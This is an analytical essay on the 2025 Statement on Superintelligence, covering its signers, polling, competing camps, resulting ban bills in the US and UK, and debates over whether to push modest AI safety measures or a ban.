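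In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement that read "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
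|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if the labs don't | Not stated | Not stated |
| How long | At least six months | – | At least until both conditions hold |
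| Some of the signers | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak |

Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* places the 2025 text between the other two. He refused to sign the pause letter, and complains that people have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. He signed the new statement because he reads it as saying that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions, not as a call to pause now.

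Mowshowitz also pointed out that the loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for some time. This argument was stronger in October 2025 than it is now, because anyone enforcing the prohibition would soon have to decide whether automated AI R&D already counts as developing superintelligence.

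### The signers

More than 700 people had signed the statement when the institute published it. They included Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the world. Hardin names three Nobel laureates besides Hinton, recognized for work in physics and economics. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with two other signatories, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The political range was unusual, including both Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

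The Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 signatures by that evening. Two days later there were over 33,000, nearly half of the 71,390 reached by July 2026. The July total includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The count doesn't measure opposition, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign.

### The poll

The institute released a public opinion poll with the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). It described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and asked how such AI should be developed. The firm's report groups the answers, and some of the shares below come from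 subtracting one published figure from another.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | About 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 4% |

The headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two rows. Hardin's announcement describes all of these people as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, but almost half of them chose "never". Support for a prohibition today is still 64%, but many of these people might not want it lifted even if scientists were satisfied. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He could get that number only by counting everyone outside the 5%, including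 people who were unsure and people happy to leave development to normal business.

The description may have made respondents more worried, because it said that many AI researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. But it mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks".

Other answers show that many people want both regulation and a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. Respondents who knew more about current AI capabilities were more cautious, with 72% of high scorers on a knowledge test in the "never" or "not until safe" groups, compared with 49% of low scorers. But 52% of respondents who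 worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

### How people with different plans could sign

Suppose one person expects scientists to learn how to build superintelligence safely within five years, and another expects them never to learn. Both can agree that scientists don't know how yet and that nobody should build it until they do. They would disagree about the prohibition only once the first person thought both conditions for lifting it had been met.

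The signers' explanations show how much their views differ. Bengio writes about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect that people may eventually build it. Moore calls creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group has since published a plan under which superintelligence arrives in 2040, called the statement "basically common sense".

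Nate Soares of MIRI signed although he has doubts about both of the statement's conditions. In a comment reprinted in *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, he argues that scientific consensus isn't enough, since a consensus of alchemists in 1100 couldn't have guaranteed a potion of immortality. He also thinks progress "shouldn't be subjected to a public veto". Another signer hesitated because the text seemed to permit superintelligence once both conditions were met, and he thought it would often still be too dangerous then. He signed because he agreed with the words as written.

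The institute let each signer add up to 600 characters of explanation. *Regardless of X* encourages signers to do so and suggests wording for several kinds of reluctant supporter. A libertarian could object to public vetoes in general but make an exception for a technology that might take control of everyone's future. Someone who thinks it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence could ask for a pause until it is safe. A third suggestion is for people who consider even a 10–25% chance of extinction too high. Amodei gives the same range for a catastrophe.

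A separate statement written for alignment researchers relied on similar ambiguity. As *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* explains, its phrase "some form of global ban or pause" could mean an indefinite pause or a temporary ban. Some researchers who agreed with the statement still declined to sign it.

The 2025 statement's open wording can't resolve every disagreement among people who could sign it. Someone may prefer that superintelligence be built safely, but would rather see it built at some risk than never built. That person could sign the statement but would oppose any step that might make the prohibition permanent.

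### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark wanted the statement to separate people as well as unite them. Soon after the launch, he argued that the AI safety community had split into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, for example because of capitalism or China, and would rather have their own company or country build it first and as safely as possible. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it. Both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so signing it didn't show which camp someone was in. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did.

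Tegmark was careful not to infer people's views from their employer. Someone at a leading company had told him that they would sign if they weren't afraid of the professional consequences. He let such people promise him privately that they would sign once five or ten colleagues did. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement encouraged colleagues to sign if they wanted to, and didn't believe the company would punish them.

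Some people in AI safety disliked the division because they feared that asking people which side they were on would turn two loose tendencies into factions. Defenders replied that the two groups are trying to do different things with very different results, and that blurring this difference helps whoever is racing. Another critic said that Tegmark had misunderstood his position, which fit neither camp. He wanted an ambitious attempt at global coordination and more safety work in case it failed, but he opposed a unilateral stop by a relatively responsible company.

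An informal poll of 39 people interested in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, found a similar spread of views. 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted to pause now, 21% would pause only if a particular event or threshold occurred, and 31% preferred other regulation. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but dividing these voters into two camps would describe their views poorly.

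Tegmark also claimed that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding safety standards like those for medicines. Amodei no longer fits that description of Camp A because he now wants a binding law. The camps still disagree about whether companies may keep building towards superintelligence while they learn how to make it safe.

### What legislators have done with it

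Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the statement in the findings of his data centre bill in March 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws protecting the public. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, but also prevent higher electricity bills, share AI's profits with the public and create union jobs. Many signers would support none of this, and they had not asked for a moratorium on data centres.

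Sanders came closer to the statement in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, American diplomats would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

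Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would make the ban permanent, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), so it drops the two conditions that allowed optimists to sign the statement. It also covers a much wider range of AI. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", whereas the statement's context paragraph describes AI that outperforms *all* humans on *essentially all* tasks. The bill could therefore cover a system that is about as good as a typical professional at many things but far from superintelligence as the signers understood it.

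The bill goes further by banning any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The list includes the ability to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It also includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors themselves say current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. MIRI might welcome that, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

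A few employees of AI companies publicly backed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support.

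In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that this was not the right approach. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the British and American bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

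Governments have agreed more easily on less specific language. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control. Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Anthony Aguirre, who now runs the Future of Life Institute, responded by demanding licences, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". These demands are easier to turn into law than the 2025 statement. Like Casar, he now wants to prohibit a way of making AI instead of a kind of AI.

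Some campaigners have avoided the word "prohibition". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

### Objections from people who take the risk seriously

The OpenAI employee who encouraged colleagues to sign the statement refused to sign it himself because he thought the text too vague to become a good law. People don't agree on what superintelligence is, let alone on what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. Tegmark responds that the details should come after the political will. He argues that people demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour", and that experts worked out the exact wording of laws against child pornography only after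 most people agreed that such laws should exist.

Dean Ball, Kokotajlo's co-author on the 2024 transparency proposal, answered that child labour is far easier to restrict in practice. He seems right. An inspector could see children working in a factory, but legislators banning superintelligence have to define the system before anyone has built it. They would probably have to prohibit something measurable instead, such as training runs above a certain size, which would also ban some harmless models. The Sanders–Casar bill shows how badly the statement can translate into law, which is a reason to draft carefully but only a weak reason not to sign.

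The same OpenAI employee feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. He thinks transparency is essential to making AI go well and that secret projects by companies or countries are terrible for safety. This is a serious problem for a ban that relies on people's honesty but less so for one with inspections, at least until better algorithms make secret projects much harder to find. Even without a ban, companies can keep their best models to themselves.

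One signatory of the 2023 extinction statement was troubled by the requirement for public buy-in, and would happily have signed this statement with the first condition alone. Decades of living in California had made him sceptical of direct democracy, and he cited Brexit as another warning. He thinks free speech, immigration and free markets survive because elites defended them against popular instinct. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions.

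The statement does not require a referendum, and elected legislators could consent on the public's behalf, as they do on other matters. The argument for requiring public consent is that everyone would bear the risk. Few earlier technologies could have killed people who had never used them or lived near them, and none could plausibly have killed everybody. However, the public might block a system that scientists had good reason to trust, or its enthusiasm might pressure scientists to agree too soon.

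Others object that a careful company shouldn't stop alone, since a less careful one would take its place. The signers asked instead for a prohibition, which would bind competitors too, and *Regardless of X* says that people can sign and keep trying to make superintelligence safe. The objection is stronger when applied to countries, because the statement doesn't specify whether one government should act before the rest. Casar has heard it from people in the tech industry, who oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

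### Dean Ball and the power to enforce

Ball's main criticism was that the statement is pleasant to sign only because it leaves out how anyone would carry it out. He thought any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". Stopping superintelligence everywhere would take global coordination, which he expected to produce a worldwide organisation with more or less unchecked power.

Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a first stage, because people need to know that many others share their concern before it is worth working out a plan. He also asked why the institution Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz complained that Ball had left only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or giving a single authority control of the world. Governments restrict many dangerous technologies without creating such an authority. The treaty MIRI's team drafted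 would concentrate power but keep a check on it by giving the United States and China a veto each.

Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signers had called for never building superintelligence. He objected to the condition about safety because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was a compromise to attract people like Ball. Ball's objection points to a real difficulty, because if scientists can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building something close to it, the prohibition could prevent the research needed to lift it. Amodei thinks researchers can still learn a great deal from present models, and the narrow reading of "development" would let them keep studying those models.

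### Common ground or dividing line

The statement unites people who would accept a stop now but disagree about what should follow. Soares, Kokotajlo and Bengio all signed it, though they have very different hopes for superintelligence. It also divides them from people who take the danger seriously but want to keep building while they learn, including some who agree with them on almost every smaller measure. For example, Ball and Kokotajlo had agreed on four transparency rules a year earlier but couldn't agree on the statement.

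Where people draw the line may depend on who else would have to stop. Sanders's data centre bill quotes Hassabis as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. It also quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Neither remark amounts to support for a prohibition, but Amodei did sign the July 2026 letter asking for the tools to slow AI down. A statement that covered every country at once, and called for a slowdown before a ban, might get some of the signatures that Tegmark couldn't.

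## Objections to concentrating on shared measures

Some pessimists, moderates and outsiders think it is a mistake to concentrate on shared measures. Campaigners have limited money, staff and access to politicians, so work on a disclosure law can take them away from work on a halt or a speed limit.

### Modest laws may use up the attention a halt needs

Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, describe talking to investors, politicians and AI safety staff about a moratorium. They kept meeting people who thought a stop would be best but impossible, and who therefore asked for something milder and kept quiet about the stop. As a result, others often told Leahy and Alfour that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. Their main target was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Applied to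 laws, the argument would be:

- Politicians learn what experts believe largely from what experts ask for.
- If experts ask only for disclosure, politicians will conclude that disclosure is enough.
- Politicians who have passed a disclosure law will be less willing to return to the subject.
- Modest requests therefore make a halt less likely.

Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, extends the complaint to model evaluations, interpretability research and think tanks, which he thinks draw money and talent away from telling lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction. His evidence is a campaign by the group ControlAI, which briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. Experts had warned that politicians wouldn't listen, but 112 lawmakers supported the group's call for binding regulation.

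A commenter was less impressed. He counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 signatories and pointed to another motion with 33 signatures. He also looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Blunt warnings win signatures, but the British government still refuses to support a ban.

The first two premises support candour more than they count against modest laws. Advocates can ask a senator for a disclosure law and say in the same meeting that they would prefer a halt. Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour criticised by name, replied that he had never hidden his view that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. He expected politicians to need clearer evidence of the risk before acting. Evan Hubinger wrote that he would press a button to stop progress towards AGI for 50 years, but he didn't think a general pause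 would be good government policy.

The third premise doesn't fit the record well. Illinois built on California's law by adding compulsory audits, and California is now considering a stricter definition of a reportable incident. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives an older example. British campaigners organised against the slave trade in 1787, won a ban on it in 1807 and saw slavery fully abolished about three decades later. Their partial victory didn't end the campaign, though a pessimist may doubt that AI campaigners have decades.

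The premise is more plausible for the FRONTIER Act, because its pre-emption clause really could use up later opportunities in the states.

Some people also doubt that a halt would reduce the danger much more than good regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave these rough estimates in reply to Leahy and Alfour:

| Policy | Greenblatt's chance of doom |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
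| A presidential order in 2024 pausing the scaling of models | 25% |
| A good regulator that reviews companies' safety arguments | 5% |
| An international stop of ten years or more, starting with chip manufacturing | 3% |

By these figures, the regulator would achieve 30 of the 32 percentage points that the full stop would. Greenblatt said he hadn't considered the numbers carefully, and they partly reflect his belief that a world capable of such policies would also be doing other sensible things. His regulator would also make companies stop when necessary, which SB 53 gives nobody the power to do. His estimates therefore support strong regulation but provide little support for disclosure alone.

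### A shared word may hide a disagreement

Some pessimists also worry that the coalition exists only because its members haven't noticed how much they disagree. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls this a "conflationary alliance", a coalition held together by a word that its members understand differently. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (Critch, 2023) bases the idea on about 30 informal conversations in which he asked people what they meant by "consciousness". He recalls 17 different answers, and more than 80% of the people he told about the others' answers seemed surprised. Nearly all of them could still agree that consciousness matters.

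Critch argues that an alliance around an ambiguous word grows because of confusion over its meaning, and that its members resist clarifying the word because they would then split into factions. This differs from Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, where people support the same specific measure for different reasons. Critch lists "safety" and "alignment" as possible examples of such words but doesn't argue for them. One way to test whether a word hides disagreement is to replace it with a definition and see who still agrees.

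Agreement on transparency holds up fairly well when proposals become specific. Ball and Kokotajlo turned the idea into four specific rules, and both still supported them. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* also call for companies to disclose their safety measures. Agreement would probably end if transparency meant publishing algorithms, but no current law requires that.

Moderates and pessimists can support the same "safety" measure while disagreeing about what "safety" means. A moderate may call a model safe when tests and safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A pessimist at MIRI thinks that passing such tests is very little evidence about a superintelligence. Both can support a law requiring a "safety framework", but only the moderate will think that a good framework justifies building the next model.

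Eli Tyre interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants. In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's essay, he said he thought many of them argued for regulation by talking about biological weapons, although an AI takeover worried them more. Tyre didn't consider this lying, since they believed in both dangers. But lawmakers who hear mostly about weapons may write rules that suit weapons better than a takeover. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt.

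People who agree to "a pause" may be agreeing to very different amounts of protection. Greenblatt objected that Leahy and Alfour used the word both for AI companies ceasing to train larger models and for a stop to all progress, including better chips and algorithms. If only the companies stop, chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI could advance suddenly when training resumes. Greenblatt thought a sufficient pause would be closer to asking Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He estimated a 25% chance of doom if only the companies stop and 3% if all progress stops.

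The remedy is to campaign for a written rule instead of a word. The coalition will lose some members, just as the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement about extinction did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition. The smaller number of supporters is still useful to a politician who needs to know how many votes a specific bill might get.

### Advocates of a ban may discredit modest measures

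Some people who want modest measures would rather keep their distance from campaigners who want a ban. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues that few people follow the AI safety debate closely, so visible protests will shape what everyone else thinks of AI safety. He expects opponents to use the movement's mistakes against anyone who works on AI safety, and shared funders will make it easy to link the two. He also fears that politicians will start to dismiss real public concern as manufactured by activists. He thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

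Research on protest offers some evidence for the opposite view. In the "radical flank effect", a movement's more demanding wing makes its moderate wing look reasonable, so moderate demands become easier to grant. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). According to Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, he concluded that radical groups brought the moderate ones more money from white donors. But donations might have risen for other reasons, and experiments can better separate the possible causes.

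*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one campaign group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, and then about a second, moderate group, which was always described in the same way. In the climate experiment, the moderate group's average support score was 73.2 when the first group had damaged property and thrown stones at cars, and 69.3 when it had marched peacefully. The difference was small given how widely the answers varied.

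Support for the moderate group did not differ significantly whether the first group had the radical aim of ending fossil fuel use within a year or the milder aim of phasing it out in cars and buildings over 15 years. This matters for AI because MIRI's aims are radical but its methods, such as books and treaty drafts, are not. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that calling for a ban either helps or hurts modest measures. Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast between them.

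*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in a study of a real protest. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A UN climate summit overlapped with the protests and may explain part of the overall increase.

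Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies, though. The link was slightly negative but too weak to distinguish from chance. A politician deciding on a disclosure bill will care more about support for the policy than about the popularity of the group proposing it.

The largest of these experiments contradicts the radical flank effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 French people who read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the moderate group did not benefit.

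Other studies found less harm. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protests hurt the protesters' reputation but not support for climate action. In a 2025 survey experiment, Joly also found that people disliked obstructive protests but didn't significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

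Violence and property damage are the main danger to a coalition, and most AI campaigners avoid both. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist. The campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, according to Transformer. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but doubts that the public will do so in this case. Moderates can make the difference clearer by saying openly where they disagree with a ban, as Amodei does.

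So far, calls for a ban haven't stopped modest laws from passing. California enacted SB 53 in the same month that Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act two months after the Statement on Superintelligence. This timing doesn't show whether the campaigners helped. Opponents also attack moderates who reject a ban, as David Sacks did when he accused Amodei of regulatory capture.

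### Measures that everyone accepts may do little

Social Change Lab, which is outside the AI safety field, calls most AI safety advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" in a report quoted by Transformer. Its researchers think a popular movement could supply the missing pressure. The worry about shared measures is that a rule nobody opposes probably places little burden on AI companies, and so is unlikely to change what they build.

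The table shows how far each kind of measure had progressed by December 2026. A bill counts as stalled if Congress is unlikely to pass it before it lapses in early January.

| Kind of measure | Already law | Pending | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and tests | California, EU; New York and Illinois to follow | – | FRONTIER Act |
| Incident reporting | California, EU; New York and Illinois to follow | – | FRONTIER Act, AI Incident Reporting Act |
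| Whistleblower protection | California, EU | – | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Yearly outside audits | Illinois, from 2028 | – | FRONTIER Act |
| Chip export controls | US rules since 2022, since loosened for some chips | AI OVERWATCH Act, MATCH Act | – |
| Chip location checks | – | Chip Security Act | – |
| Power to suspend dangerous models | – | – | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act |
| Speed limit on automated research | – | – | No bill yet |
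| Ban on superintelligence | – | – | Sanders–Casar bill |

The disclosure and reporting laws support the objection. California's fines are tiny for the companies that face them, and its law arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Progress has also been slow. The first compulsory audits in Illinois will come more than three years after the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. Successes can be reversed, too. Transformer notes that President Trump cancelled a 2023 order by President Biden that included transparency rules for AI developers.

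The chip bills are harder to dismiss as painless, because they may become law within weeks even though they could cost companies such as ASML a lot of money. But they got this far mainly because Congress wants to beat China, so pessimists and moderates can't count on the same votes for a measure that would slow American companies.

The record doesn't show that campaigners would have achieved more by asking for stronger laws. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the less demanding SB 53, and the Sanders–Casar ban has stalled.

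The most important measure missing from the table is the power to suspend a dangerous model, because disclosure can't reduce risk much without it. Amodei and MIRI both want governments to have at least this power, so it is also a shared measure, but it would noticeably constrain companies.
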